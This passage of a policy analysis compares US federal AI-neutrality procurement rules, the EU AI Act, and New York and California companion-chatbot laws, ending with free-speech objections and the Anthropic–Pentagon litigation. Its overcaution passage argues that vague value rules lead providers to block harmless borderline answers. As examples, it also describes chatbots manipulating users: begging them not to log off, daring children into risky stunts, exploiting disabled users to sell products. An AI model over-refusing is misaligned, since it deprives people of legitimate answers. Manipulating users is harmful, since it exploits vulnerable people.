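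This makes the principle much easier to apply. A contracting officer, the official who signs and manages a federal contract, can read a system prompt in an afternoon, but would struggle to decide from a thousand answers whether a model is neutral. But a system prompt shows only the instructions the company added last. If a developer fine-tuned the model on the preferences of like-minded raters, the prompt won't show it, though a good evaluation might.

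Disclosure also may not reach the end user. The exception covers judgments that are readily accessible to that user, but the vendor sends its documents to the agency's procurement staff. The Labor Department economist may never see a file that the vendor gave a contracting officer the year before, and the order doesn't explain whether that file satisfies the exception. An official who disliked the free-market model could also point out that the exception applies only to the ban on encoding judgments, not to the requirement that models be neutral tools.

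### The December 2025 memo

The order gave the budget office 120 days to write guidance, and the office issued memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. When the memo quotes the neutrality principle, it leaves out the words "such as DEI". The omission doesn't change the order, but it gives agencies a more even-handed text to copy into their contracts.

The memo applies to any large language model that a federal agency procures, however the agency plans to use or modify it. It covers models inside other software, such as a chatbot in a records system. It excludes AI that a contractor uses for its own administration and models that an agency is examining in an investigation. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to free open-source models, but the Office of Management and Budget wants them to check such models against the principles before using them.

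Agencies must consider whether to apply the requirements to language models they build themselves and to other kinds of AI. When they buy image or voice generators, they have to use the memo's guidance on documents only "where practicable". This limit is a little odd for image generators, since two of the order's three examples of bias were about pictures.

The memo exempts national security systems, which are roughly those used for intelligence, secret communications, military command and weapons. Agencies already have separate policies on AI for these systems, but the memo encourages them to apply its requirements there too as far as practicable.

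An agency that wants to buy a covered model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

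A large developer probably has most of this on its website already, and none of it directly shows whether a model is neutral. The memo therefore lets an agency ask for more, depending on how it will use the model. The agency may ask for more documents for a public chatbot than for an internal one. The memo notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

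An agency may also ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, whether any of the training took place abroad, what kinds of output its filters block, and what instructions the system prompt gives the model for questions that are open to interpretation. It may request the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as the memo's example of paired prompts on political topics. For example, the vendor might ask for a speech in favour of a tax cut and a speech against it, then compare their quality. A reseller may have to disclose any filters, fine-tuning or system prompts that it added to another company's model.

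The memo tells agencies to avoid, where possible, requiring vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a contracting officer could not identify a model's political leanings by inspecting them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, which must include a process for employees to report outputs that violate the principles. These reports let the government check compliance without relying on the vendor's documents. But they depend on which employees complain and about what, so an agency could receive many reports of one kind of bias and none of another.

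New solicitations had to contain the terms immediately. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend one. The memo directs agencies to label the transparency requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which would help an agency end a contract for default if the vendor refused to correct a problem. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract this way also pays the cost of taking the system out of service.

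The order has no expiry date, so if the memo lapses on 11 December 2027, agencies will still have to buy only compliant models but will no longer have instructions for checking compliance.

Trump had presented the policy as a ban, but the memo made it closer to a documentation requirement. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) makes this contrast in its title. The law firm still advises vendors to review the new clauses carefully, because they could lose the contract if they breach them.

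### What agencies did with it

Agencies moved at different speeds. The Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a February memo, sets procedures for buying AI by contract and describes them as a way to balance innovation, governance and public trust. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) came on 8 May, two months after the deadline for new policies. It responds directly to the budget office's memo and is mandatory across the department, including the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. It covers how the department develops, integrates and uses AI systems, as well as how it buys them.

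The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October, more than seven months after the deadline. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon memo calls compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the language to the risk of the purchase. The memo supplies three templates: one for staff who need a model to choose which transparency requirements apply, one telling vendors what documents to send with their bids, and one with wording for the contract. Because the White House memo exempts national security systems, the templates will probably matter most for office assistants and other routine software.

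### The standard clause and its three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) had more influence than any single department because it negotiates contracts that other agencies use. It published a draft standard clause on 6 March 2026 and a second draft on 17 June. The second draft was softer overall but stricter about the Unbiased AI Principles. The final text came at the end of September and was much weaker on the principles than either draft.

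The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI systems and restored the reference to DEI that the budget office had left out. It also dropped the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. A vendor with a free-market system prompt could comply with the order by disclosing the prompt, but would have breached the draft's terms even after disclosing it. Another provision barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", so a company could not have met the neutrality requirement by making its model decline political questions.

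Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares the March and June drafts of the clause. In June, GSA withdrew the ban on refusals, limited the clause to language models and removed the mention of DEI. But it made the duty stricter by requiring contractors to ensure that a system followed the principles, where the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. The June draft also listed the ways a company might introduce a slant, such as its choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

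| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make commercial efforts to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that it does | Make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factually |
| Ideological content | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" | No express ban |
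| Government tests | At any time, with no duty to reveal them | At any time, but GSA must reveal them if it acts against a contractor for bias | Automated assessments, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

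Companies and trade groups objected to the June draft in more than 75 comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that firms that run other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Nvidia worried that the rule could keep open models out of federal work, because a publisher that gives its model away has no contract with the government and can't accept duties under one.

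These are good objections, mostly about control and responsibility. A reseller, for example, can't retrain a model it doesn't own. Chinese companies made a similar choice in 2023, when they complained that the draft rules demanded impossible accuracy but didn't comment publicly on the values. American vendors went slightly further by complaining that the principles were vague.

Civil liberties groups criticised the principles more directly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and three other organisations asked GSA in August to remove the "ill-defined" requirements, though they welcomed other changes in the June draft.

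GSA's final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The remaining requirements are close to the truth-seeking principle. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions, and must acknowledge uncertainty. It must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model more biased or less truthful.

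Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it shows "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", according to Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version would do much less harm but that officials could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor.

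Anex-Ries has a point, because parts of the neutrality principle remain. If asked, contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, even though the clause no longer lists those principles. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means.

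The word "unsolicited" protects the economist who asks for a one-sided argument. It gives less protection to the vendor with the free-market system prompt, because users may not have asked for a slant even if it is public. That vendor could satisfy the order by disclosing the slant, yet still fail a government test and have its model suspended.

The order requires agencies to include terms in every new contract that make the model comply with both principles, but GSA's clause no longer clearly requires neutrality. The clause also caps decommissioning costs, while the order sets no cap. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore need to add its own wording, perhaps from a template like the Pentagon's, and vendors could end up with different neutrality terms from one customer to the next.

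The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. It does not apply to models that contractors use only in their internal systems. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November. For now, the clause operates as a policy that departs from GSA's own regulations, and GSA still has to take it through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments.

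### Refusals and terminations

As of early December 2026, no agency was publicly known to have refused a model or ended a contract for violating the Unbiased AI Principles. This is weak evidence that vendors comply or that agencies don't care. The Pentagon's templates and GSA's clause were less than two months old, and vendors get time to fix a problem first. Agencies also have less visible options. Under GSA's clause, an agency that dislikes a model's answers can suspend it at any time, and any agency can let a contract run out and buy from a competitor without proving that anyone broke a principle.

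## Rules based on rights and conduct in Europe and US states

The European Union, New York and California regulate many of the same models that US federal agencies buy, but they focus on how a product affects people and don't test a model's opinions. A companion app may defend or mock patriotism, as long as it doesn't trick a lonely user into a seriously harmful decision or ignore a message about suicide.

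### The case for regulating harm and leaving opinions alone

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI practices that EU law bans rest mainly on human dignity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the aim is to stop companies from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". On this view, the law should prevent others from bypassing a person's judgement and let that person reach their own conclusions.

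Officials and companies can also use evidence to argue about whether an AI product caused harm, whereas a company's logs can't settle whether a reply was patriotic enough. If a talking toy dares a child to climb higher and higher and the child breaks an arm, a court can examine the logs and the injury.

People who agree on little else can support a rule of this kind. They may all want to stop chatbots from defrauding pensioners, for example, and none of them has to fear that the next government will use the rule against their opinions. This matters a great deal in the EU, whose 27 member states want to sell each other software under one set of rules but would struggle to agree on a list of approved views.

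Rules based on rights and conduct work best when someone can point to an injury. Some harms, such as an AI companion drawing a student away from her friends, build up too slowly for that. Lawmakers then have to wait for better evidence or make a judgement about how people ought to live.

### Union values and Charter rights in the AI Act

Some of the language in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) resembles that of Chinese rules. One passage describes it as vital that AI develop "in accordance with Union values", and another includes the goal of companies "creating AI systems in line with Union values". Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union lists these values as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights. Four of the six also appear by name among China's core socialist values. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out more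 specific rights based on the Union's values, such as privacy, free expression and protection from discrimination.

Both passages are recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles of a European law. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, much as a Chinese regulator can use a purpose clause, but a company can't breach a recital. Article 1 makes protecting Charter rights one of the Act's purposes, but no article requires a chatbot's answers to reflect or uphold Union values, so a chatbot doesn't break the Act by arguing for absolute monarchy or for abolishing the EU.

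Charter rights take practical effect through separate duties that start on different dates. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of these duties and added new bans. The table combines that regulation's dates with those in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
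|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
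| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

### Manipulation and vulnerable users

Article 5 of the Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It separately bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Future of Privacy Forum lists what a regulator has to establish under the ban on manipulation:

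- a company put the AI system on the market, into service or to use
- the system used one of the three kinds of technique
- the technique was meant to distort people's behaviour, or did so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- the resulting behaviour caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The regulator also needs a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm, but it doesn't need to prove that the company intended any of them. In that respect, the European ban goes further than China's 2026 Human-like Interaction Measures, which forbid providers from making dependence an objective, and further than the American ban on judgments that developers encode intentionally.

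The requirement of significant harm narrows Article 5's ban on manipulation a lot. Suppose a companion app begs a user not to log off and she stays for another 20 minutes. The app has manipulated her, but 20 minutes is hardly significant harm, so the app probably complies with Article 5, although European consumer law might still apply. If she stays up every night for months and loses her job, a European regulator has a much better case. The Chinese Measures forbid this tactic whether or not it harms anyone.

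The Commission's own examples are more extreme. They include a toy that keeps children interested by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and a therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of users' cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. Advertising that appeals to emotion stays lawful if it is transparent and accurate. A chatbot that misleads people by inventing facts also falls outside the ban if the company has warned them this can happen.

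The guidelines come closest to regulating opinions when they discuss subliminal techniques, which can include techniques that shape a person's values and opinions as well as their decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds this criterion highly subjective, but a regulator would still have to show both that there was harm and that the technique bypassed the user's judgement. A chatbot that openly argues for a political party does not use such a technique.

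The European Union's newest bans concern content. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They also may not sell a system that foreseeably makes such material if they haven't taken reasonable precautions. The EU acknowledges in the regulation that these bans interfere with free expression, but considers this justified because the bans are closely tailored. For example, the ban on sexual images doesn't cover cartoonish ones. An official applying it has to decide whether an image shows a real person and whether that person consented, which doesn't require judging the image's moral worth.

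### Hiring tools, disclosure and large models

The Act's strictest continuing duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The list does not include ordinary chatbot conversations about history or politics.

A provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. If a company mostly hired men for 20 years and trains a hiring tool on those decisions, the tool may learn to prefer men. The provider can test for this by comparing how the tool scores equally qualified men and women. Being able to test for bias makes the duty far more workable than China's rule that an AI companion's training data must meet the requirements of the core socialist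 values. The provider still has to use judgement, because it often can't equalise both how often the tool shortlists men and women and how often it wrongly rejects good candidates of each sex.

To check for bias, a company may need data that European privacy law protects especially strongly, such as people's ethnicity, religion or political opinions. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data if no other data would do, and requires them to delete it afterwards. The 2026 amendments extend this permission to other AI systems and models. A chatbot company may therefore use such data to check whether its model gives worse advice to Muslims than to Christians, though this provision doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

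Before using a high-risk system, some organisations must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city that wants to use software to rank applicants for social housing would have to describe who could be harmed and how, and what staff would do if something went wrong.

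None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them partly because the European standards bodies missed April and August 2025 deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Even after December 2027, a hiring tool already on the market by then will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. For now, the Act's references to Charter rights have least effect in hiring and lending, where a biased system can deny someone a job or a home.

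Under the disclosure duty, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. Companies that publish deepfakes must label them.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have their own rules. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them (including with hostile prompts), reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risks to include serious negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". That last phrase is about as vague as anything in the Chinese Measures. A voluntary code of practice narrows it somewhat by requiring developers who sign to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

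Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo point out in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) that these duties cover a model before anyone builds a product around it, but many risks depend on the product. A developer can train a model not to encourage self-harm, but only the company that runs the app can show a warning, interrupt the conversation or call an ambulance. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, doesn't clearly fill this gap. The Commission can use it against the social network X for spreading illegal content made by the chatbot Grok, but perhaps not against Grok itself. Bassini and Palumbo want to extend that law's risk duties to chatbots and, in exchange, give their providers some protection from liability for what the chatbots produce.

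The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, which must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's principles or take other suitable measures. The treaty names democracy as a value but does not require governments to make chatbots praise it.

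### Companion laws in New York and California

New York and California regulate AI companion apps themselves, which the EU's rules for AI models mostly don't cover. In a 2025 survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers AI that simulates a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes customer service bots and tools for work or research. Operators must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. They must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The law has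 no special rules for minors. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Penalties can reach 15,000 dollars a day and go into a suicide prevention fund.

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, defines a companion as a chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. Singer and Sheehan observe that neither state's law makes entirely clear whether general chatbots count. The word "only" in California's exclusion suggests that a product like ChatGPT could count, because people use it for company as well as for work.

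California requires less disclosure to adults than New York does. In California, an operator must tell an adult that a companion chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. An operator that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial and, by default, remind the minor every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's law as the first companion chatbot law with protections designed for minors. These protections depend on what the operator knows, so a company that never asks users their age will have to provide them to fewer minors.

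California's suicide rules are stricter than New York's. Operators may not run an AI companion without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and referring users at risk to a crisis line. They must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. These figures could eventually show how often people tell companions that they want to die, which nobody outside the companies now knows.

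Anyone who suffers an actual injury because an operator broke the California law can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation. A teenager whose app skipped three reminders might claim $3,000, but she would have to show that the omissions injured her. That could be difficult, since a missed reminder rarely has a visible effect by itself.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have done more about dependence. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, it would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular audits by independent third parties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the ban because it saw too little evidence that chatbots caused addiction serious enough to justify government intervention. Business groups opposed the audits as expensive and of doubtful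 benefit. Lawmakers removed both provisions. A year later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child safety bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

### Value embedding and procedural defence

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Xin calls the Chinese approach value embedding and the American one procedural defence. He or she tests the two state laws and China's December 2025 draft against five aims: openness, protection from manipulation and dependence, privacy, safety and accountability. On openness, the American laws only require an on-screen notice, while the Chinese draft also covers training data. New York's law does not address flattery or dependence. Neither state adds privacy rules for companions, because both rely on general privacy law. On safety,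 both states concentrate on suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese draft also covers extreme emotions, dependence and threats to a user's property.

Xin argues that these differences come from different assumptions about the user. American lawmakers imagine a rational adult who, given accurate information, can decide how close to get to a machine. Chinese regulators imagine a member of a family and a society who is vulnerable to clever design and may need help before serious harm occurs. Under the American approach, a person whose AI companion has made her lonelier but not suicidal may have to prove fraud or a defective design to get any remedy. The criticism is strong, and the example of the student and her friends shows the same weakness in harm-based law.

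It is less clear that American lawmakers chose their approach because they see AI as a neutral tool. The first version of California's SB 243 would have regulated addictive design, and industry lobbying and doubts about the evidence help explain why the final version didn't. Xin also notes that American courts have treated computer code and platforms' decisions about what to show people as protected speech. A legislator in Sacramento may therefore distrust companion apps as much as a regulator in Beijing does and still write a narrower law. The 2026 limits on chatbot sessions fit this explanation better than the idea that lawmakers see AI as neutral.

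The CAC also reduced the contrast when it softened the draft's duties on suicide crises, elderly users and breaks. But its final rules ban virtual partners for minors, and neither American law does.

| | New York | California's SB 243 | China's 2026 Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns that it is AI | All users, with a reminder every three hours | Adults who might be misled; known minors, with a reminder every three hours | All users, with a reminder if they show signs of dependence |
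| Reminder about time or breaks | None | Known minors, every three hours | All users, every two hours |
| Suicide risk | Refer to a crisis service | Refer, publish the protocol and report yearly | Offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | No special rules | Limits on sexual content | No virtual partners or relatives; a special mode with parental controls |
| Named political values | None | None | Core socialist values, in output and training data |
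| Enforcement | Attorney general | Injured people | Regulators |

Most rows of the table describe consumer protections that would be ordinary in any of the three places. Without the core socialist values and the other political content rules, a California senator could propose much of the Measures. Singer and Sheehan think the resemblance may not be an accident, because Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often borrow from it. The term "value embedding" therefore fits a few important clauses but is misleading for the Measures as a whole.

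The American and European rules embed values too. California's reminder is based on the view that a child shouldn't talk to a machine for three hours without a break. The AI Act bans most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, although some employers would find it useful, because lawmakers put workers' dignity and privacy first. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the practices banned by Article 5 "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". Leaving adults to manage their own attachments is also a moral position, since it ranks their freedom above their protection.

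European lawmakers mostly used their values to decide which conduct to ban, and officials enforcing a ban look for a manipulative technique, an injury or a missing consent form. Under the Chinese Measures, officials also have to compare an AI companion's reply with the core socialist values. The European duty to reduce risks to society as a whole is an exception because it requires developers and officials to judge what is bad for a society. Critics object to some European rules on free-expression grounds for related reasons. A company can at least challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel it, and neither the Commission nor a political party makes the final decision on what the Charter means.

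## The case against state-prescribed viewpoints

Some free-expression groups object to all state value requirements, including the American one. They hold that no government should choose an AI model's viewpoint, even a neutral one, because officials would then decide what counts as patriotic, moral or balanced. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC told a Washington panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that people in government always want to control which viewpoints a new medium carries. She called this probably the largest free-speech danger in AI.

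### Vague values and cautious providers

The argument from vagueness is that a company required to uphold harmony, or the priority of the spiritual over the material, can't know beforehand which answers an official will reject. The company may have to suspend its service if it lets a bad answer through, but it usually loses very little by blocking a harmless one, because the user never sees what the model would have written. A sensible company therefore blocks every borderline answer, and the public loses answers that nobody in government asked the company to remove.

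The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* similarly predicts that developers who face broad liability for a chatbot's advice will restrict what it can say, starting with some of the information users find most useful. The Russian platforms that cut films before the values law took effect seem to have reasoned the same way.

This argument depends on lopsided penalties, which a government can change. China's GB/T 45654 already limits refusals, though a provider can still train its model to give the blandest acceptable answer. EPIC was right to call the American principles ill-defined, but vendors have less reason to overreact because they get time to fix a slanted model.

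A government could also remove the vagueness by publishing its test questions, as Russia may do, along with model answers. Providers would then know exactly which viewpoint to express, but that isn't what the critics want. Vagueness is a good reason to object to the Chinese and Russian rules as written, but not to a precise value requirement.

### The right to seek and receive information

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, would apply even to a precise rule. It gives people a right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas", including across borders, as quoted in The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. A state may restrict this freedom only through a law, and only where the restriction is necessary and proportionate to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order,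 public health or morals.

Critics add that hundreds of millions of people now get information from chatbots, so a rule about a chatbot's answers restricts what information they can receive. They also argue that a value requirement applies even to answers that endanger none of the listed aims.

Suppose a student in Chengdu asks a chatbot why Japan surrendered in August 1945. If the chatbot plays down the atomic bombs because its provider fears how officials would react, she learns less about what historians think. To justify the restriction, the government would have to explain whom a fuller answer would harm. Chinese officials could cite ideological security, but they would still have to show that the restriction is necessary when the government can already make its case about the war through the school curriculum and newspapers it controls.

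The treaty gives critics the least legal help against China's rules, which interfere most with what people can read. China signed the treaty in 1998 but hasn't ratified it, while Russia and the United States are parties to it. Russia's law leaves unapproved models lawful, and a US agency that rejects a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it. The treaty binds states and doesn't apply directly to private companies.

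One government's speech laws may also affect users in other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found some of the models significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. It asked its questions in English and couldn't determine the cause, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The models may have absorbed a bias from their training data, or the companies may have weighed their legal risks. Either could happen without a government order to a developer, so the findings are evidence of the harm but don't show that value requirements cause it.

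### What a government may demand as a customer

In US law, the objection has to be narrower, because a government has to choose something when it buys software. Critics accept that an agency may set terms for the model it buys, but argue that it may not use the contract to control what the company says elsewhere. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 2013, when it struck down a rule that required groups fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money.

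A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has tested the limits of the government's power as a customer, although it concerned how the military could use a model, not the model's opinions. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

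Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts weigh its practical needs against the other side's right to speak. Lin held that this lenient test didn't apply, because a permanent ban across the government and a boycott by contractors went far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win even under it.

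A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result in a related case about the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. Two of the three judges, in an opinion quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on military AI for years, and the Pentagon had still given it a share of a $200 million contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon excluded Claude only when Anthropic refused the contract term. The third judge thought the exclusion had no basis in statute and didn't address the speech question.

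The appeals court's account of the timing persuasively explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains less well why contractors had to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. In a brief supporting the company, the taxpayers' group TPAF (2026) called such penalties unconstitutional conditions outside the relevant contract. Thayer (2026), however, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to what the military needs from a critical supplier. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, and in late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected that the full court would probably rehear the case.

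Under either ruling, an agency could probably refuse a model because it gives slanted answers to the agency's own staff. An official who threatened a company's other business because its public chatbot criticised the president would have a much weaker legal case. The Unbiased AI Principles are mostly lawful by this distinction, since they set terms for what agencies buy. A company can also leave its public model unchanged and sell the government a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. A small developer may not be able to afford two versions, but a court would probably regard that as a business problem.

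Neither court decided whether a model's values are speech. Lin expressly left aside Anthropic's claim of viewpoint discrimination. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

This matters most for rules that go beyond government purchases. If the First Amendment doesn't protect a chatbot's answers, Congress could require every chatbot in the country to be patriotic. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thinks the government could then ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

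The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not change the selection just to achieve a better balance of views. That reasoning would count against a general neutrality law. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decisions to an AI tool.

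In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) applies *Moody* to chatbots, arguing that a developer acts like an editor when it selects training data, sets goals for the model's behaviour and decides what the model should refuse. Barthold also relies on the public's right to receive ideas, whatever their source.

The comparison with an editor is imperfect, because an editor can read an article before printing it, while a developer never sees most of its model's answers. The argument from the right to receive ideas avoids this problem, because a reader in Ohio has an interest in an uncensored answer about the president even if no person wrote it.

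Opponents reply that a chatbot's output isn't speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. Megan Garcia made this argument in her suit against the company behind Character.AI, which she filed after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case* describes how she cited an old case about Blackie, a talking cat. The judges in that case refused to consider whether anyone had violated Blackie's right to free speech, since a cat isn't a person.

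In May 2025 the trial judge in Garcia's case ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. But the judge declined at that stage to hold that the words were protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The student article *The Listener’s First Amendment* contrasts the ruling with *Walters*, a defamation case against OpenAI in which the court treated ChatGPT's output much like a publisher's speech. The issue arose again in October 2026, when a widow told a federal court that free speech can't shield OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

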